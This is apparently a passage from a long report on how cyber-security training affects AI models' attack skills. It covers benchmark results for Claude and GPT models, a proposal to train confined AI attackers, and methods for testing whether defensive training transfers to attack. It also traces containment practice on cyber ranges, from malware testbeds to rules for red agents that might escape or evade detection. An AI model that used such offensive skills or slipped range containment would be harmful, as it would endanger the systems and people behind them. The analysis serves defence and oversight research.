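Anthropic followed an earlier, more active policy with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in autumn 2025. It saw criminals and spies already using AI to scale up their work and did not want to rely on general progress alone to equip defenders, so its researchers gave the model the defensive training described above, which left out advanced exploitation and malware.

Anthropic's main evidence that this helped is largely from tests of attack skill. It used 37 problems from Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag problems from security competitions. With ten attempts at each problem, Sonnet 4.5 solved 76.5 per cent, compared with 35.9 per cent for Sonnet 3.7, released seven months earlier. Sonnet 4.5 also did better with one attempt than Opus 4.1 did with ten. One problem took it 38 minutes, and Anthropic estimates that the same problem would have taken a skilled person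 at least an hour.

CyberGym is closer to a defender's work because it uses real open-source software. In its main task, the agent receives a general description of a known vulnerability and has to find and trigger it. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 28.9 per cent of tasks when Anthropic limited spending to $2 a task, and on 66.7 per cent with 30 attempts and no such limit, at about $45 a task. Anthropic has since dropped CyberGym because the best models now score at or near the maximum.

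The agents also came across vulnerabilities that nobody had reported. Sonnet 4.5 found one in 5 per cent of targets with a single attempt, and in over 33 per cent of projects with thirty. If every attempt had the same chance p of success, and one attempt did not affect the next, the share of projects with at least one find after k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at 0.05 and k at 30, that comes to 79 per cent, more than twice what Anthropic observed. Some projects must therefore have been much easier than others, and extra attempts on the hard ones mostly failed. But thirty attempts still found new flaws in more than six times as many projects as one attempt did. Someone judging a model by a single attempt per target would badly underestimate what an attacker who keeps trying could get from it.

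Patching was the one clearly defensive skill with a published score, and it was the weakest result. Claude itself compared the model's patches with human-written ones and judged 15 per cent of them equivalent. The true share of good patches may be higher, because a flaw often has more than one good fix. Anthropic's staff checked a sample of the best-scoring patches by hand and found that they worked the same way as the human ones. Anthropic regards patching as harder than finding flaws, because a patch must remove the flaw without changing what the program is supposed to do.

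Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for security risks, gave a more restrained assessment of Sonnet 4.5's attack skills in *Claude Sonnet 4.5 Cybersecurity Capabilities Evaluation*. The evaluation used private challenges that are harder than public ones. Sonnet 4.5 did better than earlier models in nearly every category but failed most of the hard challenges. Sometimes it listed several possible solutions, including correct ones, but never tried them. Irregular concluded that the model would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

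None of these results shows what the defensive training did, because Anthropic published no scores for a version of Sonnet 4.5 without it. Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4.5 are different models, so the 40-point difference on Cybench combines the defensive training with seven months of other improvements. Anthropic writes that Claude gains cyber skills as it improves generally. The defensive training might account for most of the difference or very little of it. It is also unclear whether leaving exploitation out of the training limited that skill, because a model that learns to find flaws has learned the first part of exploiting them.

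### Training the search for vulnerabilities

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from February 2026, was the first model that OpenAI had "directly trained to identify software vulnerabilities", according to the company's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026). Anthropic had already trained Sonnet 4.5 to find vulnerabilities, so the main new step was OpenAI's decision to combine such training with its strictest cyber safeguards. OpenAI wanted to help defenders find and fix flaws faster while slowing down misuse.

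GPT-5.3-Codex was also the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its own risk rules. A model is High if it removes a bottleneck to large-scale attacks. It could do this by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company had no definitive evidence that the model could do either, but could no longer rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's tests.

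OpenAI's own tests and Irregular's give rather different pictures:

| Test | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: capture-the-flag tasks | 67.7% | 67.4% | 77.6% |
| OpenAI: CVE-Bench, flaws in web applications | not given | 87% | 90% |
| OpenAI: cyber range scenarios passed | 7 of 11 | 8 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| Irregular: network attack | 100% | 68% | 86% |
| Irregular: vulnerability research and exploitation | 80% | 75% | 72% |
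| Irregular: evading detection | 53% | 52% | 53% |

The range produced the largest gain, from 53 to 80 per cent of scenarios. Some of the new successes were substantial. In one, the model worked out unaided that a server was running a modified program and then found the flaw in it, where earlier models had needed hints. But a scenario counts as passed if the model succeeds once in 16 attempts, and with only 15 scenarios, each moves the score by almost seven percentage points. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed nine, one more than the newer GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI also notes that the range lacks the monitoring and clutter of a real network.

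The capture-the-flag result is hard to interpret. OpenAI's announcement shows a ten-point gain, but the system card reports that the two Codex models performed at the same level on professional challenges, with no material change in peak performance.

Irregular's *Model Evaluation* found GPT-5.3-Codex "materially similar" to both predecessors. It scored slightly lower than both on vulnerability research and exploitation, the category closest to the new training. It completed none of the scenarios in CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and carry out a multi-stage attack. However, Irregular ran the older models with different agent software, so small score differences don't mean much. The tests also measure attack skills, so a model could have become much better at finding flaws in source code without scoring higher.

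By contrast, Opus 5 had no deliberate cyber training, yet five months later it completed about a third of the nine CyScenarioBench challenges that Anthropic ran. The comparison is rough because the two companies used different set-ups, but it suggests that a newer general model can outperform an older one that had special training, at least on attacks that need long planning.

Direct training may have added little in this case because the earlier models were already good. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) had advertised "significantly stronger cybersecurity capabilities" two months earlier. As with Sonnet 4.5, the published tests compare successive models, which differ in more than their vulnerability training.

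The protections around the model changed more clearly. OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse harmful actions against other people's systems, monitored its conversations, tracked risky accounts and sent some suspicious requests to a weaker model. Later in 2026, the company gave GPT-5.6-Cyber more attack training, including training on exploit chains.

### Training attackers and confining them

Zhuo and colleagues want defenders to train capable attackers on purpose. Their case begins with the attacker's costs. Write p for the chance that an attempt succeeds, V for what a success is worth to the criminal, and c for the cost of trying. An attack pays on average when

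pV > c

Suppose, with invented figures, that a break-in at a small firm is worth $5,000 and one attempt in a hundred succeeds. An attempt is worth $50 on average. No criminal would pay an expert $2,000 to make it, which has protected small firms until now. An AI agent whose attempts cost $20 each earns an average of $30 per target and can attack thousands of targets. It doesn't have to be an expert hacker, because a failed attempt loses only $20.

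Zhuo and colleagues also argue that developers can't prevent such attacks by restricting their own models. Filtering training data leaves a model's general reasoning in place. An attacker can retrain a freely downloadable model until it stops refusing, and nobody can monitor a model that runs on the attacker's own computers. Filters that examine single requests can also miss an attack made up of harmless-looking steps. They conclude that defenders need to know in advance how automated attacks will work, which requires having automated attackers of their own.

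They think training would produce better attack agents. Most of the agents they reviewed were general models following a fixed workflow that experts had designed, and such agents do not improve with experience. A cyber range could supply the experience needed for training. It records each step of an intrusion and gives a clear signal for reinforcement learning, because an exploit either works or fails.

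Zhuo and colleagues propose three safeguards. Developers would first save the attacker in versions, test each version on standard measures of attack capability, and assign it to a release tier that sets where it may run and what it may do, with tighter limits on stronger versions.

The attacker would also stay inside audited ranges, which would be faithful copies of real systems, cut off from the public internet. It would have only the tools it needs. Tamper-evident logs would record every tool call, so that defenders could learn from failed attacks as well as successful ones.

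Finally, the attacker would never leave the range. Developers would turn its records into suggested patches and tests that check whether an old flaw has come back. They would also use the records to train separate agents that only detect attacks, trace their causes and repair the damage, and release those agents instead. The contractor in the hospital example already does a simple version of this by keeping the red agent and handing over only the blue one.

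Zhuo and colleagues answer three objections, one of which is that expert attack agents are hard to train. They agree that good attack data is scarce, labelling it takes experts, current agents handle specialist tools poorly, and attacks keep changing. They call for machine learning and security researchers to work together, and accept that ensuring only responsible people use a trained attack agent would be harder still. Since refusals alone may not be enough, they suggest controls in the surrounding system that give only authorised people access to the strongest abilities.

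Another objection is that criminals may not adopt such agents, because real attacks require stealth and discipline and the agents are unreliable. Zhuo and colleagues reply that criminals adopted phishing kits and other cheap tools while these were still unreliable, and that automating even part of an attack changes its cost. The last objection is that AI progress might stall. In February 2026 they called it risky to plan on that, and the difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 a few months later supports their view.

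None of these replies addresses a weak point in the argument. In explaining why access controls on ordinary models fail, Zhuo and colleagues write that even restricted models can leak or be copied. A trained attack agent kept on a cyber range is also a restricted model, and its leak would do more harm. They could answer that criminals will build such agents anyway, so a leak would add less harm than it seems. But a leak would add more harm the further the defenders' agent is ahead of the criminals' agents, and the proposal is for it to be ahead.

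The third safeguard also assumes that an agent trained on attack records can learn to repair without learning to attack. This is plausible for the hospital's blue agent but much less certain for a language model, which can write any command. Zhuo and colleagues' work is a position paper and reports no experiment in which they trained such a pair of agents.

### What speaks for each choice

Unlike refusals and account checks, removing a model's cyber skill could still protect against misuse after the weights are stolen. If a filter or a missing module really removes the skill, someone who copies the weights doesn't get it either. This makes the approach attractive for models that anyone can download, because the developer can't step in later. It suits a defensive product badly, because its users need much of the knowledge that the developer would remove.

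Leaving cyber tasks out of training takes little effort, and the run then produces few working exploits or successful attack trajectories for anyone to steal, whatever the finished model can do. This makes sense for a general model whose developer will test it for attack skill anyway.

Training on defensive tasks is the natural choice for a company that sells code review or repair, because its customers want those skills. It should also produce fewer exploits than attack training. The model will still find undisclosed vulnerabilities during training, and someone has to keep them secure.

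Directly training a model to find vulnerabilities, or to exploit them as GPT-5.6-Cyber was trained to do, is easiest to justify when the developer runs the model on its own servers and can monitor its use. Defenders then get the skill early, and the developer can withdraw access from anyone who misuses it. The same training would be hard to justify for a model the developer plans to give away, because the developer could not monitor its use.

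Training a confined attacker is worth the risk when the defender needs an opponent that adapts and the organisation can already protect the range and the weights trained in it. A national laboratory may meet both conditions, but the hospital's contractor may not, and it can try a fixed attack tool first. If the blue agent then fails because the tool was too predictable, the contractor has a reason to train a red agent and a score for the new blue agent to beat.

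## Testing whether defensive training produced attack capability

To find out what defensive training adds to a model's attack skill, researchers need an experiment in which only the training data changes. The published scores for Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3-Codex don't come from such an experiment. Researchers have run parts of it on open models, whose weights anyone can download, but no one seems to have published the full experiment.

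### What a convincing test needs

The researchers take three copies of one base model. They leave one alone, train another on ordinary programming tasks, and train the third on the defensive data, giving both trained copies the same amount of training. All three then attempt the same attack tasks with refusals switched off and with the same tools, time limit and number of attempts. None of these tasks appeared in either set of training data.

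Suppose, with invented numbers, that the untrained copy completes 10 per cent of the attack tasks, the copy with coding practice 22 per cent and the copy with defensive training 30 per cent. Write S for these scores. The gain that is specific to the defensive data is

T = S(defence) − S(coding) = 30 − 22 = 8 points

The defensive training raised the score by 20 points, but ordinary coding practice would have supplied 12 of them, leaving 8 attributable to the defensive data. Those 8 points should inform the decision about whether to include the data. Anyone guarding the finished model should use the full 30 per cent score, because a thief could exploit the skill regardless of which training produced it.

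Using a single base model rules out the possibility that the trained model did better only because it was newer or larger. The coding control is needed because security practice also teaches general habits. *CVE-Factory* (2026) describes training an open model, Qwen3-32B, to repair vulnerabilities. The model's score on a repair test rose from 5.3 to 35.8 per cent, and its score on Terminal Bench, a test of general command-line work, rose from 12.5 to 31.3 per cent. Attack agents also work at a command line, so if the model had improved at attacks too, these figures would not have been enough to tell whether it had learned about vulnerabilities or just become better at using a computer.

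Testing models on tasks they haven't seen rules out memory as an explanation for their success. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* points out that when a vulnerability is already public, a model's success can reflect both reasoning and recall. When three copies of one model are compared, whatever the base model remembers should help all three about equally. Overlap between the test and the added training data is a bigger danger, because it helps only the copy trained on that data.

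Equal budgets matter because the agent software around a model can change its score by as much as training does. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CyberFactory*, tested one model with three ways of managing its record of earlier steps, which can grow too long for the model to read at once. Its score ranged from 45.6 to 58.1 per cent, although the weights and the one-hour limit per task stayed the same.

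The researchers also have to decide what counts as an attack task. *CyberDualEval* (2026) splits each of 430 tasks into explaining a vulnerability, triggering it and exploiting it. Defenders need the first two skills as much as attackers do. *CyberGym* (2025), a set of 1,507 tasks from 188 software projects, tests triggering. *ExploitGym* (2026) tests the next step, exploitation, by giving an agent a triggering input to turn into a working exploit. A second AI agent checks that the exploit used the intended flaw.

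Defensive training could therefore raise a CyberGym score substantially without changing an ExploitGym score. If a transfer study reported only one of these scores, readers could not tell how far the skill had spread.

### Counting repeated attempts

With thirty attempts per project, Sonnet 4.5 found new flaws in a little over 33 per cent of projects. Its success rate on single attempts was 5 per cent, from which the formula 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ had predicted 79 per cent for thirty attempts.

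The formula goes wrong because it uses one average p for every project. If each of n projects has its own probability pᵢ, the share with at least one find is

(1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᵏ]

Suppose that each attempt has a 15 per cent chance of success in one third of the projects and no chance in the rest. The average for a single attempt is still 5 per cent. After thirty attempts on each project, the model should have found something in nearly every project in that third and nothing elsewhere, which gives 33 per cent. Other mixtures would fit the published figures too, but any variation in difficulty between projects lowers the result below the 79 per cent expected if every project had the same 5 per cent chance.

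Testers therefore cannot calculate a thirty-attempt score from a one-attempt score and have to make all thirty attempts. In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a model with 14 billion weights that they had trained on capture-the-flag tasks. On university-level tasks, it scored 7.7 per cent with one attempt and 9.6 per cent with two. If every attempt had the same, independent chance of success, the two-attempt score would have been 14.8 per cent. Before this training, the model's score rose from 2.0 per cent with one attempt to 3.0 per cent with two.

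Those four numbers also show how giving models unequal numbers of attempts distorts a comparison. Training added 5.7 points when both models had one attempt and 6.6 points when both had two. Giving the trained model two attempts and the untrained model only one would make the gain appear to be 7.6 points. The difference is small here, but it can be much larger when developers report the best of sixteen or thirty attempts, as some do.

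It is best to report success rates for both a single attempt and many attempts, because a criminal searching a copy of some software for flaws can retry all week, while one already inside a company's network may get only one attempt before somebody notices.

### Practice on capture-the-flag tasks

Cyber-Zero and its successor, CTF-Dojo, come closest to measuring what attack practice alone adds. For Cyber-Zero, the researchers collected 6,188 public write-ups of how competitors solved capture-the-flag tasks. One language model then played a competitor while another simulated the computer being attacked. The second model could read the write-up and sometimes gave hints. The researchers kept only the runs in which the first model found the correct hidden string, and used 9,464 of them for training.

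*Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt 658 old competition tasks as working software in isolated containers. Two open models solved 274 of them, some with the help of write-ups, and the researchers trained on just 486 successful trajectories.

Both studies trained models from the Qwen3 family and tested them on the same 323 tasks, of which 91 were at school level, 192 at university level and 40 at professional level. The table gives the share of tasks solved with one attempt.

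| Size of model | Before training | After Cyber-Zero | After CTF-Dojo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion weights | 13.3% | 23.2% | 18.9% |
| 14 billion weights | 20.1% | 29.1% | 25.7% |
| 32 billion weights | 22.0% | 33.4% | 31.9% |

The largest model solved 71 tasks before training, 108 after Cyber-Zero and 103 after CTF-Dojo. The studies meet most of the requirements. They compared each model with its own untrained version, limited every attempt to 40 turns, and removed training material that overlapped with the tests. Cyber-Zero excluded every competition that the tests draw on, which is stricter than removing individual tasks.

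Zhuo and colleagues did not train a matched coding control. Their closest comparison is a test of SWE-agent-LM, a family of models that other researchers had trained on software engineering. The version with 32 billion parameters solved 12.7 per cent of the tasks, compared with 23.2 per cent for a general model of the same size, and the smaller version solved none. They conclude that software engineering skill does not transfer to security.

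That conclusion is probably too strong. The small model failed because it couldn't follow the test software's instructions, so its failure is weak evidence about its security knowledge. The software engineering models also differed from the Cyber-Zero models in the kind and amount of practice they had. Still, the result counts against the idea that any coding practice would have produced the same gains.

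Cyber-Zero used no cyber range and broke into no computers, because a language model made up the computer's replies. A developer who watches only the ranges would miss attack skill produced this way. CTF-Dojo needed very few trajectories. If the red agent won only one in ten of the 5,040 games that the hospital's contractor has on record, the contractor would have more successful trajectories than CTF-Dojo used, although it is unclear whether a model would learn as much from each game's record of a network intrusion.

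The researchers released Cyber-Zero's code in an Amazon Science repository (*Cyber-Zero*, 2025) that was still receiving updates in February 2026. They promised to release CTF-Dojo's code and data pipeline on publication. In both papers, they acknowledge that such work makes attack agents easier to train, but argue that open research with safeguards is still better for defence.

All of this is practice at attacking, whatever its purpose. It shows that skill gained on some capture-the-flag tasks carries over to others, but provides little evidence about a model that has practised only repair.

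### Training on defensive tasks

In CyberFactory, Yang and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, on a mix of three kinds of task: triggering known vulnerabilities, patching them and answering security questions. The trained model, OpenAegis, triggered 58.1 per cent of the flaws in CyberGym, up from 29.6 per cent for the base model. Both models used the same agent software and had one hour per task.

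The gain is large, and the shared base model makes it easier to interpret than most. But the training included triggering flaws, so the result can't show that patching practice helped. There was also no coding control. Some of the training tasks came from ARVO and OSS-Fuzz, two public collections of software flaws, and the security company NSFOCUS says CyberGym's tasks come from the same collections. Yang and colleagues do not mention removing the overlap, so some of the 28.5-point gain could come from memorisation.

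They also found that training changed how the model worked. The model submitted five or more candidate answers in 10.4 per cent of its runs before training and only 2.0 per cent afterwards. It had learned to check its answers before submitting them, which is as much a general habit as a security skill. The team released its training tasks and the model, warning that the model carries risks and that users' intentions should be checked.

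*CyberForge* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to purely defensive training. The researchers planted 1,034 vulnerabilities in copies of 80 open-source projects. They then trained models on successful repairs of those copies, made by stronger models or in some cases by the model being trained. A model with 31 billion weights improved from 58.0 to 72.7 per cent on a test of 150 real repairs. The training projects were all in C or C++, yet the models also improved on repairs in three other programming languages.

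CyberForge's method of checking demonstrations also helps containment as a side effect. Each planted flaw comes with a demonstration that triggers it, and the researchers accept the demonstration only if it works on the altered copy and fails on the original project. If someone stole the collection, its thousand demonstrations would not work on the software people actually use.

Lbath and colleagues looked closely at where the improvement came from. They write the repair score as

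score = c × q_v + (1 − c) × q_u

where c is the share of tasks on which the agent tests its repair after making it, q_v is its success rate on those tasks, and q_u is its success rate on the rest. For a model with 12 billion weights, c rose from 20.7 to 82.7 per cent while q_v hardly moved. The model had become much more likely to check its work and no better at repairs once it did. The 31-billion model already checked its work on most tasks, and there q_v rose by 10.1 points.

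The small model's new habit would probably help an attacker as well, since an agent that tests its exploits should produce more that work. The larger model's improvement might be more specific to repair, or it might reflect a better understanding of flaws, which an attacker could also use. Testing exploitation before and after training would help settle this, but Lbath and colleagues report only repair scores. No published study appears to have trained a model on detection or patching alone and then tested whether its exploitation improved.

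This gap is surprising because the experiment would not be hard to set up. A team could run the CyberForge models and their untrained versions on ExploitGym. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) describes nearly the right design, with an attack model and a defence model built from the same open model with 80 billion weights. However, the training data mixed attack and defence, and the researchers would have to separate them before a cross-test could show much about whether defensive training produced attack capability.

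Such a study would also need enough training data to make a negative result informative. The 12-billion-parameter CyberForge model scored 3.6 per cent after training on 220 trajectories, down from 8.7 per cent before training, but 16.0 per cent after 880 trajectories. The 14-billion-parameter model in the CTF-Dojo study also showed no gain at 100 trajectories. A team that tested for transfer after a short trial run might therefore find none, and then produce it in the full run.

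### General progress as the rival explanation

Anthropic attributes the attack skills of Claude Mythos Preview, the model whose release it limited in April 2026, to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. If that is right, a developer could remove every security task from training and still produce a model with strong attack skills. T would then be close to zero in the three-copy experiment, because coding practice would raise attack scores as much as defensive practice does.

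The attack skills are well documented. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compares Mythos Preview with earlier models on two exploit benchmarks led by academic researchers. ExploitGym uses 898 vulnerabilities that developers have already fixed, and gives the model two hours for each, with some common protections switched off. ExploitBench uses 41 fixed vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, with its protections on. It awards credit for 16 steps towards a full exploit, so its scores distinguish near misses from complete failures.

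The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* adds results from a cyber range that imitates a company network. A complete takeover involves 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours.

| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitGym: working exploits of the intended flaw | 15 | 157 |
| ExploitGym: working exploits of any flaw | 36 | 226 |
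| ExploitBench: flaws that gave the model full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 21 of 41 |
| Company network: average steps completed | 16 of 32 | 22 of 32 |
| Company network: complete takeovers | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The exploit counts rose much more than the range score. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview exploited the intended flaw more than ten times as often as Opus 4.6. Cheng and colleagues report that earlier models could also trigger the ExploitBench flaws, so the models differ mostly in what they can do after triggering one. The range score also covers exploring the network and moving between machines, which Opus 4.6 already did fairly well.

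Mythos Preview's 157 successes on the 898 ExploitGym tasks are also more impressive than they look. ExploitGym estimates that only 60 to 70 per cent of the flaws permit the kind of exploit the test requires, and on that estimate the model managed roughly a quarter of the possible ones. The row for "any flaw" is the better guide to danger, because an attacker can do harm by exploiting a flaw other than the intended one.

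Ten attempts is a small sample, and three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 11 to 60 per cent. The institute gave the model up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and its results were still improving at that limit, so an attacker with a larger token budget might do better. On separate expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time.

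Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview is about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 3 to 13 months. Early testers disagreed about the model partly because they had used two versions, an internal checkpoint and the stronger one that Anthropic gave to partners in April. The institute's first evaluation reported no complete attack on a second range, a copy of an industrial plant, but Epoch AI notes that the April version later completed the attack in three of ten attempts. Anyone who compares a model before and after training should therefore record which checkpoint produced each score.

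Epoch AI is much less sure that Mythos Preview was a large advance in finding flaws. Serious vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 large organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered defenders up to $100 million in credits to search for flaws, so the rise could reflect more searching rather than a better model. In curl, a heavily checked open-source program, the model found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

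These results show that Mythos Preview can attack, but they don't test Anthropic's explanation of why it can. Anthropic knows what went into the training, but it has published no comparison with a version that differed only in its security data. The best evidence for the explanation is that Opus 5 became much better at exploits than Opus 4.8, although Anthropic had left cyber tasks out of both models' training. The software engineering models that did badly in the Cyber-Zero tests are evidence against it. The two findings may be compatible, because narrow practice at fixing bugs can make a small model rigid, while broad improvement in a very large model helps with nearly everything, including attacks.

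General progress may be a more worrying explanation for attack capability than defensive training when it comes to containment, because a developer can delete a training set or keep it on a guarded range, but can't do either with a model's ability to write and understand code.

Newer scores show further gains, but they are hard to compare across reports. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 completed 36.7 per cent of runs on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of multi-stage attacks, compared with 29.2 per cent for Mythos Preview and 16.6 per cent for Opus 4.8. In the figures Anthropic published with Opus 5 in July, Mythos 5 scored 47.0 per cent and Opus 4.8 scored 24.4 per cent. The model names were the same, so the tasks or the set-up had probably changed. The gap between the two models was similar both times, so comparing models within one set of results is safer than comparing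 them across sets.

### Active defenders and working services

Range scores can overstate what a model would achieve against a real company. The AI Security Institute's ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alerts, so an agent could score well by trying every possible way in. The institute therefore limits its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended networks, as it later did with Opus 5.

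These omissions could cause a transfer test to understate how much attack capability defensive training produced. Such training might teach a model what defenders look for, and so how to avoid notice, but a range without defenders would not measure that skill.

Irregular designed FrontierCyber to restore some of the missing difficulty. It tests models on real phones, databases and online services with their normal protections, and the testers plant no flaws and suggest no route of attack. Irregular plans to add challenges in which the model must also avoid triggering alerts. Because the software keeps changing, Irregular advises comparing models only on the same version of the benchmark and at the same time. A transfer test would easily meet this condition, since the researchers can run all three copies of a model in the same week.

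Most tests measure only attack. Of the roughly fifteen benchmarks in Epoch AI's index, just one focuses explicitly on defence. One published exception is *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025), which tested the same model on both attack and defence. Two teams of AI agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4, each had to protect a vulnerable machine and break into the other team's identical one. The teams played 23 matches of 15 minutes each, which gave 46 results for attack and 46 for defence.

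| Outcome | Share of 46 team results |
| --- | --- |
| Attack: gained access to the other team's machine | 28.3% |
| Defence: patched at least one vulnerability | 54.3% |
| Defence: patched one and kept all services running | 23.9% |
| Defence: patched one, kept services running and let nobody in | 15.2% |

The model was nearly twice as good at defence as at attack by the easiest measure, but slightly worse at defence by both stricter measures. The defending agents often broke other things while fixing a flaw, for example by changing unrelated remote-access settings. A hospital would not want many of these patches if they prevented a possible intrusion but were certain to break its records system.

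The data are too thin to support Balassone and colleagues' description of the stricter results as near-parity between attack and defence. The difference between gaining access and patching without breaking a service was 4.3 points in favour of attack, with a 95 per cent interval from 13.6 points in favour of defence to 22.3 in favour of attack. The set-up was also uneven, because defenders started with full control of their own machine and attackers started with only an address. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and some of the researchers work for the company that makes the agent software.

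The experiment involved no training, so it doesn't directly measure transfer from defence to attack, but its scoring method is worth copying. A team that trains a defensive model could run the untrained and trained versions through the same matches and compare their scores. If the score for patching that keeps services running rose by twenty points and the score for break-ins by two, most developers would probably accept the trade-off. If both rose by twenty, the training would have improved attack as well as defence, and the team would need to guard the model accordingly.

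## Controlling what enters and leaves a cyber range

People who train an AI attacker on a cyber range have to decide who gets in, what may run there, what may leave and what to erase afterwards. Operators of security testbeds made the same decisions long before AI agents, when the danger was malware (hostile software such as worms and viruses). Two American facilities publicly described their approach, and much of it reappears in newer guidance for AI.

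### Rules written for malware

DETER was a shared testbed, first funded by the US government in 2003, where researchers could run security experiments remotely. For experiments with real malware, staff had to disconnect the testbed from the internet and help run them. In 2007, *A Plan for Malware Containment in the DETER Testbed* (Ostrenga, Schwab and Braden) proposed a way for remote researchers to work with some real malware.

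Their plan sorted malware into four classes, loosely modelled on the safety levels of biological laboratories. It fully supported only the lower two, which antivirus software could recognise, mainly because researchers wanted their logs and results back. The testbed could automatically check that these files were clean only if a scanner could recognise the malware.

Under the plan, a committee first reviews the application. The researcher sends the malware on a disk, and staff scan it on an isolated machine. If the scanner doesn't recognise the malware, the experiment can't go ahead. The testbed's control software then puts up a firewall before switching on the drive that holds the malware. During the experiment the researcher can send keystrokes and mouse movements and see a picture of the screen, but nothing else may cross the firewall. Afterwards the software overwrites the machines' disks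 with zeros, and a scanner cleans the results before they leave. If malware leaks, a panic button disconnects the experiment from the rest of the testbed.

Strict isolation has costs of its own. Wroclawski, Mirkovic and colleagues (2008), in *A Two-Constraint Approach to Risky Cybersecurity Experiment Management*, argued that an isolated experiment is hard to set up, observe and control, and that overlooked connections can defeat the isolation anyway. They wanted the experimenter and the testbed each to impose limits, and wrote the combined result as

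C = T₂(T₁())

where T₁ stands for the experimenter's limits on what the experiment does and T₂ for the testbed's limits on what can get out.

Their example is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. The experimenter builds the worm to delete itself unless it receives a signal every 30 seconds. The testbed blocks that signal at its edge, so an escaped worm soon deletes itself. A fast worm could still spread a long way in 30 seconds, so the experimenter also limits it to one message per signal, which lets it spread by only one generation outside the testbed. This limit rules out measuring how fast worms spread, but a researcher studying how they choose targets could probably accept it.

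DETERLab's *Risky Experiment Support*, a set of instructions the testbed has since retired, shows how staff put this into practice. Researchers needed permission before any risky experiment. All outside traffic went through one machine, where a firewall allowed only the addresses, ports and protocols that the researcher had listed. Researchers had no administrator rights on that machine. DETERLab logged all prohibited traffic there but not the traffic it had specifically allowed. Leaving allowed traffic unlogged is reasonable with a known worm, but it would be riskier with an AI agent, which might find a harmful use for a connection that the operators had approved.

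The US National Cyber Range relied more on cleaning machines after each test. DARPA developed it between 2009 and 2012 and handed it to the Test Resource Management Center (TRMC), a Pentagon office. Christensen (2015), then its director, described its routine in *The National Cyber Range*. Staff specify a test, draw machines from a common pool, wire and configure them, and run the test. They then sanitise every exposed machine, restoring it to a known clean state, and return it to the pool. Christensen said this let the range reuse machines even after exposure to malicious code that nobody had yet analysed, which DETER's plan would have excluded.

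Customers could run nearly everything on the range themselves, but its staff still delivered a verified network at the start and supported the sanitising at the end. The range was in a secure facility accredited for work up to top secret level, remote users connected over dedicated military networks, and events were chosen at a monthly review. It could hold up to four events at once, at different classification levels. According to TRMC's *National Cyber Range Complex*, the range has since grown into several facilities that serve the Defense Department's testing, training, experimentation and acquisition staff. Their work includes making offensive capabilities more effective.

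### What changes with a trained agent

Cleaning the machines does not remove what an agent has learned on them. The contractor in the hospital example could wipe every virtual machine on its range and still have 28 red checkpoints, because it wants to keep the trained attacker's weights as a product. An experiment normally leaves malware unchanged, so the researcher loses little by destroying the copy on the range.

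Limits on the experiment are also harder to trust. Wroclawski and colleagues listed four grounds for trusting such a limit: the experimenter believes it holds, a tool generated the code so that it would hold, someone has checked the code, or something outside the experiment enforces it. They considered belief very weak, and acceptable alone only when the risk is very low. Instructing a language model to stay inside the range provides little more than belief, since nobody can confirm by reading its billions of weights that it will obey. Containment therefore depends mostly on enforcement from outside the experiment.

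*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, explicitly covers the training of agents. It sets out ten voluntary practices for what the agencies call "super intelligence" agents. The agencies advise operators to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit vulnerabilities and configuration mistakes. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) is for organisations that test AI on cyber work, including with reduced safeguards. The DETER and National Cyber Range rules, by contrast, are for malware and people. Ostrenga and colleagues assumed evil intent in the malware but not in the researchers, and neither description fits an agent that attacks the wrong computer without meaning harm.

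Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025), in *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, propose controls specifically for a red agent that learns. They trained one against a detector in digital twins of industrial plants, where it found ways to disrupt the process without detection, and they accept that such an agent could become a weapon. They would confine it to simulations with no possible connection to live networks, restrict access by role, and add safeguards they call "Responsible Offensive AI". Hard-coded limits would prevent the agent from attacking a plant's safety systems or causing disasters such as a toxic release. A log that nobody can alter would record everything the agent did and discovered, and a review board would approve experiments and could halt them.

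Malikussaid and Sutiyo propose these safeguards but don't test them. The hard-coded limits seem practical for an agent that chooses among fixed actions, but they would be harder to write for a language model at a command line. A red agent that can't touch the safety systems also gives the defender no practice at protecting them. If the limits are in the software around the weights, they no longer apply once someone copies the weights and runs them elsewhere.

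### Internet access

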